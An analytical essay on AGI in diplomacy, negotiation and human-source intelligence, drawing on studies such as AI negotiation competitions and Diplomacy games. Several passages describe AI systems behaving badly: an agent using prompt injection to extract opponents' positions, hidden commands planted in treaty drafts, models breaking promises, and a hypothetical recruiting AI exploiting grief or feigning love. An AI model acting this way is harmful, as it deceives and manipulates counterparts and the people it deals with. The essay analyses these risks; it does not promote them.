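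Models have also misinterpreted unfamiliar vocabulary. When the Futures Lab asked one system about deterrence in the Arctic, its answer suggested arresting Indigenous people for throwing snowballs. Benjamin Jensen, who directs the lab, told WBHM that models tend to associate deterrence with law enforcement, and he wants to train them on treaties and cables. A fluent but unfounded explanation is harder for an official to catch than an obvious error like that one. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) compared models' reasons for Romanian bills with the official ones. The leading models averaged above 4.6 out of 5 for similarity to the official reasons, but models struggled with politically unusual bills and could produce plausible reasons with no basis.

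When two governments draft an agreement, AGI could use the right diplomatic vocabulary and check each clause against all their earlier agreements. It might also find a phrase that both could sign for different reasons, but an official would have to decide whether the ambiguity was worth it. In an optimistic fictional scenario from Harvard's Belfer Center (2025), an AI platform helps Secretary of State Marco Rubio during a crisis over a Philippine ship. The platform condenses hours or days of analysis, but Rubio still approves the statement and, with it, the political decision to support freedom of navigation without naming China.

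### What depends on presence and relationships

Heumann argues that personal relationships between leaders can change the course of negotiations and that AI cannot replicate them. The part of this argument that concerns ability is weak, because an AGI that could see and hear an aide could notice the aide hesitating. Experiments cited by Chupilkin show that GPT-4 can already persuade people in structured online debates, though persuading a stranger is different from earning trust over several years. A machine would have an advantage in continuity because it could remember every conversation, while diplomats change posts every few years and their successors have to start again.

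The claim is stronger when it is about the other person's choices. The aide may confide in the officer because the officer once took a risk in return, or because the officer can get a message to a minister. An AGI could also pass on the message, but the aide would have to believe that the AGI's government listened to it. *Automatic Diplomatic* (2023) adds that diplomats may distrust a system whose reasoning they cannot follow, whether it belongs to their own country or another.

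We don't know how much officials would tell an AI system. Some might prefer it to a human officer because it would not gossip. A ministry could find out by giving willing contacts a secure channel to an AI system and comparing what they told it with what they told officers. If the contacts were equally frank with both, the remaining reasons to use a human officer would be physical presence and legal status.

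### Small and large ministries

A small foreign ministry may have one officer for the whole of Asia and nobody who knows sanctions law. AGI would supply both the regional and the legal expertise. A large ministry already has these specialists, so it would gain less on any one question, though it could ask many more questions. Liang and colleagues suggest that simulating votes could be particularly useful to smaller nations, which can use the simulations to look for allies before the actual vote.

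Large ministries have more private information to give the system. At its 2023 rate, the State Department produces about 2.3 million cables a year, recording conversations that a rival cannot download. The department also has more money for software and training. The Technology Modernization Fund's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work* puts the fund's investment in the department's generative AI at $18.2 million, which would be a large sum for many small foreign ministries.

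Openness matters as well as size. Andrew Reddie of the University of California, Berkeley, told WBHM that America's adversaries have an advantage because the United States publishes so much and they do not. Small states could use the same material. They would probably gain most at the United Nations, where drafts and voting records are public, and least when they needed to know what a cabinet had just decided in private.

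They would also depend more on foreign suppliers. The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back* reports that in July 2026 the State Department sent its posts talking points against the idea of an American technology "kill switch". This suggests that other governments already worry about being cut off. A ministry can avoid this risk by running a downloaded model on its own computers, but the model would be somewhat weaker, and a small staff would still have to test it for biases.

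### How the work would go wrong

An AI drafting a cable might invent a quotation that is not in the officer's notes, or a contact whom nobody at the embassy has met. The risk grows if headquarters also uses AI to summarise cables, because the summary can drop the caveats on a doubtful remark. Requiring each claim to link to a note or document would expose many inventions if someone checked the links.

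The desk officer could check for bias by changing details that should not matter, such as the language of the question. If the advice on the sanctions delay becomes harsher in another language, something is wrong. Replacing an ally with a rival may justify harsher advice, but the officer should be able to find the reason in the file. Trying a second supplier's model would show whether the recommendation depends on the first.

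Pozniak and Sania warn that ministries and allies could fail together because they share suppliers and model families, and that secrecy makes it hard to measure how much they share. Suppose three allies ask the same model whether the cabinet is bluffing, and it wrongly answers yes. Each ally may then treat the others' agreement as confirmation. Their papers might also list the same options in the same order or repeat the same wrong date. A government that knew which model they used could test its public statements on that model before making them.

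Using models from different suppliers would help only somewhat. In Chupilkin's study of the Ukraine war, models from three companies ranked countries in broadly similar orders, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.76, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For the sanctions question, a second contact in the host government would probably be a better check than a second model.

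## Negotiating for a state

A negotiation between states starts with preparation, then moves through talks, approval at home, signature and years of compliance. MIT Sloan's *4 seats AI can occupy at the negotiating table* lists four roles for AI: bargaining on someone's behalf, coaching a negotiator, supporting a team and mediating between the parties. Suppose two neighbouring states, A and B, both claim a strip of borderland with hills at one end and gas beneath it. A sends a delegation to settle the dispute.

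### Preparation and rehearsal

A's delegation has to learn the history of the dispute, rank A's aims, work out fallback positions and draft a text. Some officials already use AI for this. APN's *Искусственный интеллект помогает формулировать российскую позицию в дипломатических переговорах* (2026) quotes Kirill Dmitriev, a special envoy of the Russian president, who described asking a model what a diplomatic agreement might look like, and then how to make it reflect Russia's position better. APN could not tell whether the model was Russian, because Dmitriev had recently spoken of conversations with Grok, an American one. If A's delegation did this on a foreign supplier's computers, it would reveal to the supplier what A wanted and which drafts it considered too weak.

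Aid workers who bargain with armed groups for access to civilians have given a fuller account of what negotiators want. For *ChatGPT, Don't Tell Me What to Do*, Ma, Mei and colleagues (2024) worked with 32 of them, interviewing 14, building a tool based on the interviews and asking 15 experienced negotiators to compare it with ChatGPT. The negotiators wanted help understanding the context and seeing the risks of different compromises, but did not want the machine to recommend a strategy. "I just don't want to let my brain be single minded", one said. They could tolerate occasional made-up information because they already checked information with colleagues. However, they did not expect such tools to become essential and doubted that the benefit was worth the extra work.

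Some of that extra work came from the difficulty of writing good prompts, which is probably less of a problem with newer systems. Confidentiality, which 13 negotiators raised in *Using Large Language Models for Humanitarian Frontline Negotiation* (2024), is still a problem, because a list of the compromises a delegation would accept is what the other side would most like to steal.

AGI could do all the thinking in this preparation, including estimating the cost of every plausible border line overnight. It could also play the other side in rehearsals. The Belfer Center's *AI Agents in Diplomacy* describes how officials could practise on avatars of their counterparts, built from speeches, videos, emails and phone calls. An AGI could play B's foreign minister at least as well as a colleague who had studied the minister for years. It could play fifty versions of the minister, each with different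 red lines, so that A's delegation could look for an opening offer that worked against most of them.

An avatar can be wrong because its evidence is misleading. One built from speeches reflects what B's minister wants A to believe. If the minister has insisted for ten years that B will never give up the hills, the avatar will probably refuse to give them up too, even if B's cabinet has privately agreed to sell. The Belfer Center article also predicts that leaders will restrict the data available about them, add misleading data or accept short-term losses to throw off a rival's system. A's delegation could test the avatar by recording its predicted replies before each round of talks and comparing them with the real ones. It would be a bad sign if delegates stopped asking B's minister a question because the avatar had already answered it.

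### Reading the other side

Once the talks begin, A's negotiators try to work out what B values most. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents can use such knowledge. Two agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date and warranty. The researchers gave a ranked list of the other side's priorities to the buyer, the seller, both or neither, and ran 100 trials of each arrangement. They scored each side's result from 0, the point at which it would walk away, to 1, its ideal deal.

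The two scores added up to 1.096 on average when neither side had the list and 1.148 when both did. But when only the seller had it, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither had it. The agents' written reasoning showed that they identified the other side's priorities early and accurately, but they often gave the other side what it wanted without asking for enough in return. The final terms depended much more on the first price mentioned than on what either side valued. Requiring the agents to name something to give and something to ask for before each offer did not make the final deals more efficient.

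The researchers mainly used Qwen3-235B and repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. Both models date from 2025, and an AGI would by definition bargain at least as well as a skilled person. The result is still a useful warning for a ministry choosing a system, because a model that describes B's priorities perfectly may bargain poorly. In A's talks, such a model would repeatedly concede points that B cares about and get little in return.

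*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compared three small models with people in 1,000 negotiation phases from a board game. All three models offered less reassurance and shared fewer personal thoughts than people did. Reassurance would matter in the border talks, where B may worry less about the land than about what A will do once it has the hills.

### Offers and concessions

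The best-known test of AI as a negotiator used the board game Diplomacy. Seven players control the European powers before the First World War and try to capture more than half of the map's supply centres. They talk privately before each turn, then all move at once, and no agreement is binding. In 2022, Meta's AI system Cicero played 40 games against people in an anonymous online league. According to The Spectator, it outperformed 90% of human players.

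Cicero combined a fairly small language model with a separate planning program, and Meta trained it on records of human games. Wongkamjan and colleagues, cited in *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025), later concluded that Cicero won mainly through better strategy rather than better communication. Its wins were therefore weaker evidence about negotiation than they first appeared.

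Duffy and colleagues had language models play the full game without special training. Each model played France in 20 games against a small model, Devstral-Small, which controlled the other six powers. Larger models generally scored higher, and OpenAI's o3 came first. In games without negotiation, o3 beat another strong model, Kimi-K2, by 3.1 points, but with negotiation its lead was only 0.65 points, which could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that o3's good relations with its neighbours made it less likely to take their territory.

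They also tracked promises in eight games for each of four models. The share of promises broken ranged from 35% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) to 51% (Kimi-K2). The models kept most promises of neutrality but broke about two-thirds or more of their promises to support another player's units. These figures probably overstate bad faith, because failing to act counted as breaking a promise and models without special training often gave invalid support orders. The judge was also a language model, and its repeated judgements agreed only moderately well.

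*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger test that was closer to ordinary bargaining. In a competition, 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators, all running on GPT-4o-mini. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations over a chair, a lease or a job. Agents with warmer instructions reached agreement more often, which gave them better results overall when there were several issues to trade. They claimed a smaller share of each deal, while dominant agents claimed a larger one.

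The agent that claimed the most value used prompt injection, putting commands in its messages that made opposing models reveal their positions. Those opponents' ratings of the experience put it in the bottom 4% of agents. The best all-round agent worked through its own goals and limits and the other side's likely priorities before it started, and reached agreement in 81% of its negotiations. The agents also bargained with 259 people in 1,550 negotiations, and the people's satisfaction ratings correlated moderately (0.54) with those of AI counterparts.

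These were single encounters, but A and B will still be neighbours after the talks, so resentment would harm A more than it harmed an agent selling a chair. Prompt injection would also be a serious problem for states, since B could hide a command for A's system in a map file or a draft annex. If the system's advice changed suddenly after B sent a document, A would have reason to check that document by hand.

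A weaker system may also get worse deals without its owner noticing. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, AI agents spent a week negotiating for both buyers and sellers among the company's staff. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that 69 employees took part and that the deals totaled more than $4,000. On average, agents running on the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, sold items for $2.68 more and bought them for $2.45 less than agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5. Participants with the weaker model did not clearly notice their disadvantage. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), which tested supply contracts, likewise found that more capable models captured more of the available gains and were better at avoiding deals that were worse than no deal. A small foreign ministry using a cheaper model might similarly lose a little on every clause.

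### People bargaining beside a machine

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared people and models in a trading game. Groups of three exchanged coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. In the version with three colours, groups drawn from the 216 human participants achieved 59% of the greatest possible gain, and groups of AI agents achieved up to 62%. People proposed trades that looked fair, while the models made concessions that other models usually accepted. People and models never played each other, so the experiment does not show which would do better against the other.

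In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) then gave 243 people AI help in the same kind of game. An adviser suggested each move, a coach commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate moved for the player, who could not veto the move. All three ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Players could decline the help on any turn. When asked which they would choose again, 44% preferred the adviser, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while the rest wanted none.

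In an earlier experiment, groups without AI achieved 54% of the greatest possible gain. Access to the delegate raised this by 8.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the coach and 0.6 for the adviser. The delegate's result was statistically significant on its own (*p* = 0.033) but not after correction for the three comparisons (*p* = 0.10). Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to people changing or ignoring good suggestions. Time pressure may also explain some of it, because players had 60 seconds to propose a trade and waiting for the model took up about 10 of them.

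Most ministers would probably want the adviser too, and with better reason than the players had. The chips had fixed values, so overriding a good suggestion was a mistake. If A's minister rejects a profitable trade of land for gas, it may be because of a preference that nobody gave the machine. The experiment's clearest result was for the group's total gain, but a state cares about its own share. The estimated gain for individual players was smaller and not statistically significant.

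### What a board game leaves out

A could offer B a share of the gas, a railway or its vote on an unrelated matter. Pozniak and Sania find that the board game Diplomacy lacks this kind of open-ended bargaining. The game has a fixed number of supply centres, so players can eventually gain only at each other's expense, whereas A and B could both profit from drilling together.

Each player in the game decides alone, but a foreign minister needs the support of a cabinet and perhaps a parliament. A player who lies may lose an ally until the game ends, but a state that lies may suffer the consequences for decades. Most importantly for the border dispute, every player can see every army on the board, so players can hide only their intentions. States can also hide their military strength, which can cause a war that both sides would rather avoid.

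### Why states fight despite the cost

War destroys lives and property, so two states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to find one.

Suppose the borderland is worth 100 units, A would win a war with probability 0.6, the winner would take everything and fighting would cost each side 10. On average, war would give A 60 − 10 = 50 and B 40 − 10 = 30. A would accept any share of 50 or more, and B would accept any split that gave A 70 or less. Every split that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than war. The range is 20 units wide, which is the combined cost of fighting.

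Now suppose B believes that A's chance of winning is only 0.35. B expects war to give it 65 − 10 = 55, so it offers A at most 45. A insists on at least 50, so no deal exists. In general, if A puts its own chance at *p* and B puts A's chance at *q*, a deal exists only when 100(*p* − *q*) is no greater than the combined cost of war. Here *p* exceeds *q* by 0.25, which is above the limit of 0.2. If machines halved the cost of war for both sides, the limit would fall to 0.1.

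Fearon's first explanation for war is that states have private information about their own strength or resolve and a reason to misrepresent it. His second is that states may be unable to commit to keeping a bargain. He also considered disputes over things that cannot be divided, but thought these less important because states can usually compensate each other with money or concessions elsewhere.

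### Whether AGI would reduce miscalculation

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe the hope that AGI would be less prone to the cognitive limits and emotions that distort human decisions, and would therefore reduce conflict from misperception. In the example, a better analyst could correct B's estimate of 0.35 if it came from a general's vanity or from unread reports. B would not need to reach the true figure, because with an estimate of 0.4 it would offer 50, which A could accept.

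But B may be wrong because A has a weapon that B has never seen. B's AGI cannot infer a secret that has left no evidence. A could reveal the weapon, but B might then find a way to counter it. A could also say that it is strong, but a weak A would say the same thing to get a better deal. If a weak A had a 0.45 probability of winning, it would accept 35 units, and it would gain another 15 by persuading B that the probability was 0.6.

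Even if B reasons perfectly, it may then choose to risk war. Suppose B correctly believes that there is a one in three chance that A is strong and that A is otherwise weak. If B offers 50, either kind of A accepts and B keeps 50. If B offers 35, a weak A accepts and B keeps 65, while a strong A fights and B ends up with 30 on average. The lower offer is worth (2/3 × 65) + (1/3 × 30), or about 53, so B makes it and accepts a one in three chance of war. A better analyst would help B only by finding evidence of whether A is strong or weak.

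A could also offer to show B its own AGI's estimate, but B would have no reason to believe it, since A could have dictated the answer or given the AGI false data. A would have the same reason to distrust an estimate from B's AGI. Rendall and colleagues add that outsiders cannot count AI systems as they count planes or missiles, so the two sides may disagree about how much AI has strengthened each of them. One side may also have secretly broken into the other's networks, leaving the victim overconfident.

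Both sides could instead confide in a neutral machine. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) cites theoretical work by Fey and Ramsay showing that a mediator does not by itself give rational rivals a reason to tell the truth. If A were weak, it would gain by lying to the mediator as well as to B. The machine would help more if it could inspect A's arsenal and give B only an estimate, but then A would have to trust it not to leak, and B would have to trust that A had shown the machine everything.

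Yang and Nyarko's own experiment suggests that a mediator is more useful after the main bargain has been struck. They had 344 people negotiate in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In half of the experiment, an AI mediator then interviewed each party privately and proposed a revised deal, which took effect only if both accepted it. Both accepted in 65 of 75 pairs. The mediator left the price unchanged in 73 of the 75 and mostly added useful details, such as payment dates and who would handle the transfer. People with the mediator rated their satisfaction at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for those without, although some of that difference may come from the extra attention.

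They explain that a buyer hides an urgent deadline while the price is being negotiated, because the seller could exploit it, but can safely reveal it once the price is fixed. A and B could likewise settle the border first, then let a machine improve the arrangements for grazing, patrols and pipelines. States would still be more guarded than people selling a domain. If B admitted that its army could not supply the hills in winter, A would remember that weakness in the next dispute.

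### Agreement at home

A's delegation also has to win approval for the deal at home. In 1919, Woodrow Wilson signed the Treaty of Versailles, but the US Senate refused to approve it. If A's parliament will reject any share below 55, and B's ruling party will not let A have more than 60, the range of possible deals shrinks from 50–70 to 55–60.

Members of parliament would still vote on the deal, but AGI could estimate how each would vote, find that compensation for farmers would win over the doubtful ones, and draft the papers that explain the deal. It could do this during the talks, so that negotiators did not agree to something parliament would refuse.

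Negotiators also use opposition at home as a bargaining tool. If a government convinces its counterpart that its parliament will reject a weaker deal, the counterpart may concede more. AGI would make this harder for a democracy, because the other side's system could check the claim against public votes and speeches. It would be less useful for checking the claims of a closed government, whose real limits may be known only to a few people. A more open state could therefore lose some bargaining power even if both sides had equally good systems.

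### Who may bind a state

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sets out who can commit a state. A head of state, head of government or foreign minister can do so by virtue of the office. An ambassador can adopt the text of a treaty with the host country on the same basis, but needs further authority to bind the state. Other representatives normally need "full powers", a document in which their government designates a person or persons to act for it. The document isn't needed if the states' practice or other circumstances show that the states meant to do without it. The United States has never ratified the Convention, but it accepts many of its rules as customary law.

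Under these rules, a machine could draft the border treaty, compare the two language versions and check both against earlier agreements. A foreign minister could also use it to apply an electronic signature, since the minister would still decide whether to sign. But full powers designate persons, so on an ordinary reading a government could not name an AI system as its representative. If A's system sent B a message saying that A accepted 52, the message would have no legal effect unless A later confirmed it. It could still do political damage, because B would know that A might accept 52.

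The Convention may offer a way round this, because it lets states express consent by signature, ratification, an exchange of documents or any other means they agree on. A and B could sign a treaty that lets an AI system adjust the patrol schedule each month and requires both to accept the result. The system's decisions would then have legal force because authorised people had agreed to them in advance. It is less clear whether two states could let a system conclude a new treaty, since the Convention was written without machines in mind.

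A state would usually have to bear the consequences of its machine's mistakes. It can challenge its consent to a treaty if it was mistaken about a fact essential to that consent, but not if it contributed to the error or should have noticed it. A state whose minister signed without reading, relying on the system's report that the maps matched, would have a weak case. If B had hidden a command in the draft to make A's system overlook a clause, A would have a better argument, because the Convention also covers fraud by another negotiating state. Before ratifying, A would do well to have people read both language versions and compare the maps without the system's summary.

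### Compliance and binding promises

Once the treaty is in force, each side wants to know whether the other is keeping to it. Rendall and colleagues expect that AGI could help monitor arms control agreements. On the border, it could compare satellite images, customs records and inspectors' notes every day, a task that would otherwise need a large staff. A would still need permission to place sensors or send inspectors. Even a small error rate would matter. If B's vehicles made 10,000 journeys near the border each month and the system wrongly flagged one in 1,000, A would have ten false alarms a month. Repeated alarms over harmless convoys would suggest that the system was misreading the evidence, and someone would have to decide which alarms to raise with B.

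Monitoring can reveal a breach, but it does not make a state keep its promise. Suppose A and B agree on a 60–40 split that gives A the hills, and holding the hills raises A's chance of winning a later war from 0.6 to 0.8. A could then demand 70 to 90 units, leaving B 10 to 30. Fighting now is worth 30 to B, so B may prefer to fight even though both sides would prefer a lasting 60–40 split to war. A would promise never to use the hills this way, but B has no reason to believe it. This is Fearon's commitment problem, and it can lead to war even when both sides have complete information.

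Rendall and colleagues also suggest that AGI might let states make binding commitments, citing Jim Baker's *Machines and order* (2026) and William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's *Preparing for the intelligence explosion* (2025). For example, A could deposit money worth 40 units with a system that would pay it to B if A demanded more land. A could gain at most 30 units by breaking its promise, going from 60 to 90, so doing so would no longer be worthwhile. Rendall and colleagues note that states could use such commitments for coercion as well as cooperation, by binding themselves to carry out threats.

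However, A would have to lose control of the machine. If the system ran in A's capital, A could switch it off, retrain it or cut its access to the money. If it ran in B's capital, A would fear that B would trigger the payment without cause. Each side could inspect the software but would also need to know that the computers were running the inspected version. The broken promises in Duffy and colleagues' games are weak evidence about AGI, but they show why B would want more than A's assurance that its system was trustworthy.

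States already use third parties for this purpose, such as peacekeepers or a foreign bank that holds money until both sides have done what they agreed. AGI would add a judge that could quickly apply the treaty to cases its drafters had not foreseen, such as whether a new radar station on the hills counts as a military use, and that could make more kinds of promise enforceable. But A would still need to put the money somewhere it could not take it back, and if that were a bank in a third country, that country's courts or government could freeze the payment.

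## Recruiting and running human sources

Intelligence services try to persuade insiders to tell them what other states hide. A person who secretly passes information to a foreign service is a human source, and the officer who recruits and looks after that person is a case officer. Much of the work is cognitive, but the officer also has to meet people in places where both the officer and the source are in danger. Espionage is a crime in nearly every country, and a source can be imprisoned for years or killed because of a mistake.

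Mulligan (2026), a RAND researcher who served in the CIA from 2008 to 2014, argues in *Espionage in Our AI Future* that AI will make human sources more valuable. The article appeared in *Studies in Intelligence*, the CIA's journal. The newspaper columnist David Ignatius seems to expect the opposite, forecasting that human spies in the field "will become rare" (quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Why Human Intelligence Matters More in an AI World*). The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, proposes teams of people and machines in *The Digital Case Officer* (2025).

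### From spotting to handling

Suppose an intelligence service wants to know whether a rival's large military exercise is cover for an invasion. A case officer first spots someone who might know, such as a colonel on the rival's planning staff, then assesses what information the colonel can see and what might motivate the colonel to share it. Next, the case officer develops the colonel by building a relationship before asking for any secrets, and recruits the colonel by asking them to spy. Handling is everything that follows, including meetings, questions, payment and watching for danger or deceit.

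SCSP based its proposal on workshops held in 2025 with former practitioners, lawyers and people from the AI industry. The table shows how the proposal would divide the work.

| Step | What the machine would do | What a person would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting | Search large amounts of data for people with access | The final choice of whom to target |
| Assessing | Profile their motives and vulnerabilities | Subtle judgements of character |
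| Developing | Hold long online conversations under an invented identity | Deep personal trust, above all with the most valuable sources |
| Recruiting | Tailor the appeal to the person | The formal decision to recruit |
| Handling | Refine questions and watch for stress or danger | High-risk assignments and the relationship itself |

AGI could do the thinking in every row. It would still have little information about the colonel if he avoided the internet. Its assessments would also be hard to check, because nobody learns whether the people it rejected would have agreed to help.

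SCSP expects the greatest gain in scale to come in developing sources, since one system could hold hundreds of conversations at once. In its fictional scenario, which a language model wrote, an AI befriends a disaffected researcher on a message board in 2028. A human officer takes over after about a week and arranges to meet. If a system held 300 such conversations and one in 20 went well, 15 people would be waiting for a meeting. An officer who could safely meet only five of them would leave the other ten waiting.

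Some intelligence can be collected without meeting the source. CSIS's *Intelligence in a Transparent World* recounts a report that a Ukrainian woman used several dating profiles to gather information from more than 70 Russian soldiers and passed it to Ukrainian forces. An AI could have written her messages to them. But the soldiers did not know they were helping the enemy, whereas the colonel would have to decide to commit treason.

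SCSP holds that no algorithm can build the trust needed for that decision. This is hard to reconcile with its prediction that people will take an AI for an unusually understanding friend, and AGI would have the skill. Mulligan sets no such limit on AI and suggests that officers use it to prepare for meetings or even to get live advice during them. Even so, he told Defense One (*AI may revive old-school tradecraft even as it transforms intelligence work*, 2026) that the work will need "a real, essential human element" for the foreseeable future.

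A better reason for keeping a human officer is that the officer also takes a risk by meeting the colonel. The officer may be expelled or arrested, while a machine faces no comparable risk. The officer's risk gives the colonel some evidence that the service is serious about avoiding discovery. The service could offer other evidence, such as a promise to move the colonel's family abroad, but only a government can keep that promise.

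SCSP also warns that a source who discovers that a trusted friend was a machine may feel betrayed and stop cooperating. This objection is mainly to the deception, and a service could avoid it by telling the source from the start, though nobody knows how many people would risk their lives knowing they were dealing with a machine. According to SCSP, ethical services generally make sure that sources understand the dangers they are accepting. A system rewarded only for recruitments might instead exploit someone's bereavement or pretend to be in love with them. AGI would understand the objection to this at least as well as a person would, but it might do it anyway.

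### Sources who invent their reports

Some sources make things up because they want more money, have lost their access or are working for the other side. Mulligan expects AI to make this more common. A convincing fabricator used to need a good memory, a talent for storytelling and, usually, an intelligence agency's help to forge supporting photographs or documents. Generative AI supplies all of this. A programme manager in the rival's defence ministry who has never seen the invasion plan could now sell a plausible account of it every month.

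AI can also help check sources. Mulligan cites *Deception detection based on micro-expression and feature selection methods*, a 2025 study of a system that tries to detect lies in video from facial movements, gaze and head position. The study reports about 98% accuracy on two existing public video datasets. Mulligan adds that this is a laboratory result and that field performance would "doubtless be less impressive".

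Even 98% accuracy would produce mostly false accusations if few sources were lying. Suppose a service interviews 1,000 sources, ten of whom are lying, and the system is right 98% of the time about liars and honest people alike. It would catch about ten liars and wrongly accuse about 20 of the 990 honest sources, so about two out of three accusations would be false. It would also judge a colonel truthful if he sincerely repeated a false plan that the general staff had planted.

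AGI would make an intelligence service better at checking a source's story against everything else it knows. However, a fabricator with AGI could invent a story consistent with all public information. The service's remaining advantage would be secrets the fabricator's AGI had never seen, so services that already had few good sources would find it hardest to test new ones.

Mulligan also suggests letting an AI make first contact with walk-ins, people who approach a service and offer secrets. Many of the best sources in history began this way, but most walk-ins are lying, disturbed or working for a hostile service. This could spare officers some dangerous meetings. But turning away a genuine source would be a serious loss, and the service might never discover the mistake.

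### Why human sources might become more valuable

Mulligan's argument for the lasting value of human sources mainly assumes that AI does not exterminate or subjugate humanity and that people keep access to some information worth stealing. AGI is compatible with both assumptions. The second becomes weaker if governments hand more of their planning to machines, because fewer people will know the plans. Mulligan accepts that this would reduce the overall value of human sources.

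Mulligan starts from the falling price of technical collection, such as satellite imagery and intercepted communications. Anyone can now order commercial satellite images with a resolution of about 30 centimetres, so having them gives a state little advantage over its rivals. He compares this to horse betting, where gamblers with statistical models beat experienced judges of horses in the 1980s. Now that every serious gambler has a model, the small remaining edge increasingly comes from what the models miss. By the same logic, if several states can see tanks at a military exercise, the advantage goes to the one that knows whether the president has ordered an attack.

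The comparison treats skill and access as the same thing. AGI would judge a horse as well as any expert, so instinct would no longer be scarce. Access to a decision that had left no trace would still be scarce. Axios' *For James Bond, the mission is less possible* (2019) quotes retired CIA official Mathew Burrows making much the same point, that a spy who can win a decision-maker's confidence and learn the next move will still have work.

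Most decisions leave traces. If AGI could infer from fuel deliveries and hospital preparations that an attack was 95% likely, a human source's report would add less than it does to an analyst who is only 60% sure. A president who discussed the decision to attack with an AI adviser would also leave a record that someone could steal. In such cases, AGI could reduce the marginal value of human sources.

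Mulligan's claim is about the value of one more source, and he says it is compatible with having fewer sources overall. Spies could therefore become rarer, as Ignatius predicts, while each remaining spy matters more.

Mulligan's second argument concerns disinformation. He imagines a state that hides its 20 important telephone calls a day among 200 fake ones. Only one call in 11 would be real, and a service that intercepted them all might be worse off than before. A source who knew which calls were real could make the intercepts useful again, even without knowing what anyone had said.

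A listening service with AGI would search intercepted calls for inconsistencies that reveal fakes, but the state faking the calls could use AGI to remove them, and it is hard to say which side would succeed. A human source would help the service only if they knew which calls were real, and a careful state would tell very few people. Mulligan concedes that AI fabrications can also affect human reporting, but expects the problem to stay manageable because officers can test a source over time. A long record of accurate reports is good evidence that a source is reliable, though a double agent can build one by passing on true but minor secrets.

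Mulligan's last argument is that officers and sources will have reason to go back to meeting in person or leaving material in agreed hiding places if AI can imitate any voice or face, and perhaps break encryption. These methods give the officer confidence that a message came from the source. He adds that they would still work if an AI escaped human control and compromised telephones and email.

Imitation alone does not support this conclusion. A digital signature depends on a secret key, so a perfect copy of the colonel's voice could not forge one. For the argument to hold, AI would have to break the encryption, steal the key or trick the person who holds it. AGI would be at least as good at this as the best human attackers, but defenders would have it too, and Mulligan allows that AI might end up strengthening encryption. A meeting would still have one advantage, because a signature cannot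 show whether the colonel signed under threat.

Mulligan also thinks that people should put less trust in messages they do not receive in person, because AI can tailor them to persuade. His own suggestion that AI advise officers live through an earpiece weakens the case for trusting in-person conversations more, because a potential source has much the same reason to be cautious of an officer who is repeating a machine's words.

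### Whether pervasive surveillance would end the practice

Mulligan describes his three arguments as largely independent, so that if one fails the others survive. But all three depend on an officer being able to reach a source without exposing them. If that isn't possible, learning the president's decision could be more valuable than ever and officers could still have no way to do it.

CSIS's Emily Harding writes that pervasive surveillance is making traditional methods of running human sources "dangerously obsolete". She cites a senior CIA technology officer who said in 2018 that in many places local security services no longer needed to follow CIA officers to know where they were. SCSP adds that switching off a phone can itself attract attention.

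Criminals as well as states can do this. DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Efforts to Mitigate the Effects* (2025) describes how a drug cartel hired a hacker in Mexico City. The hacker identified an FBI official at the American embassy, obtained the official's call and location records, and used the city's cameras to see whom the official met. According to an FBI agent on the case, the cartel used the information to intimidate potential sources and witnesses, and sometimes to kill them. The audit reports that some people in the FBI and CIA call the threat "existential".

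Mulligan agrees that AI will make intelligence officers' work harder, mainly because it can search recordings that nobody had time to watch. He argues that a security service still cannot investigate everyone who drops a paper cup on the street, though it can investigate every suspected intelligence officer who does. This makes an officer's cover, the false reason for being in the country, much more important.

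AGI would weaken the limit that false alarms place on automated surveillance. Suppose a capital's cameras record 200,000 brief encounters between strangers each day, one of them a secret exchange, and software wrongly flags one innocent encounter in 1,000. That makes about 200 false alarms a day, far too many for a small team of detectives to investigate. AGI could investigate all of them for the price of the computing. It could not tell what passed between two people if no camera saw it, but it could work out which of them to watch next.

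Security services can also keep the recordings, so a colonel who met an intelligence officer safely in 2026 might be exposed in 2036 by a system that did not exist when they met. A sensible source would consider that risk, and an intelligence service that was honest about it would probably recruit fewer people.

None of this shows that human sources will disappear. Surveillance differs between countries, and some sources can travel to a safer country. Harding herself thinks that public and commercial data can fill some of the gaps but cannot fully replace secret collection.

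### Which parts people would keep

Mulligan would keep people involved in the relationship with the source and in choosing where to meet. He wants people to choose the meeting place because a rival could run the same software and predict its choices, while an officer's idiosyncratic judgement might be harder to predict. This reason is weak, since a machine can also choose at random and people are often more predictable than they think. Ignatius forecasts that few people will remain in the field.

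SCSP is more concerned with who is accountable for the operation. Besides the decisions in the table, it would require a person to approve any action that carries serious legal, diplomatic or moral risk, and would make a named officer responsible for everything the AI does. This requirement would still apply after AGI because it concerns authority. The CIA's leadership also seems to want a mix of people and technology. *L'intelligence deve accettare il rischio tecnologico, dice il capo della Cia* (Bondi, 2026) reports that the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, expects future officers to move between human sources and code.

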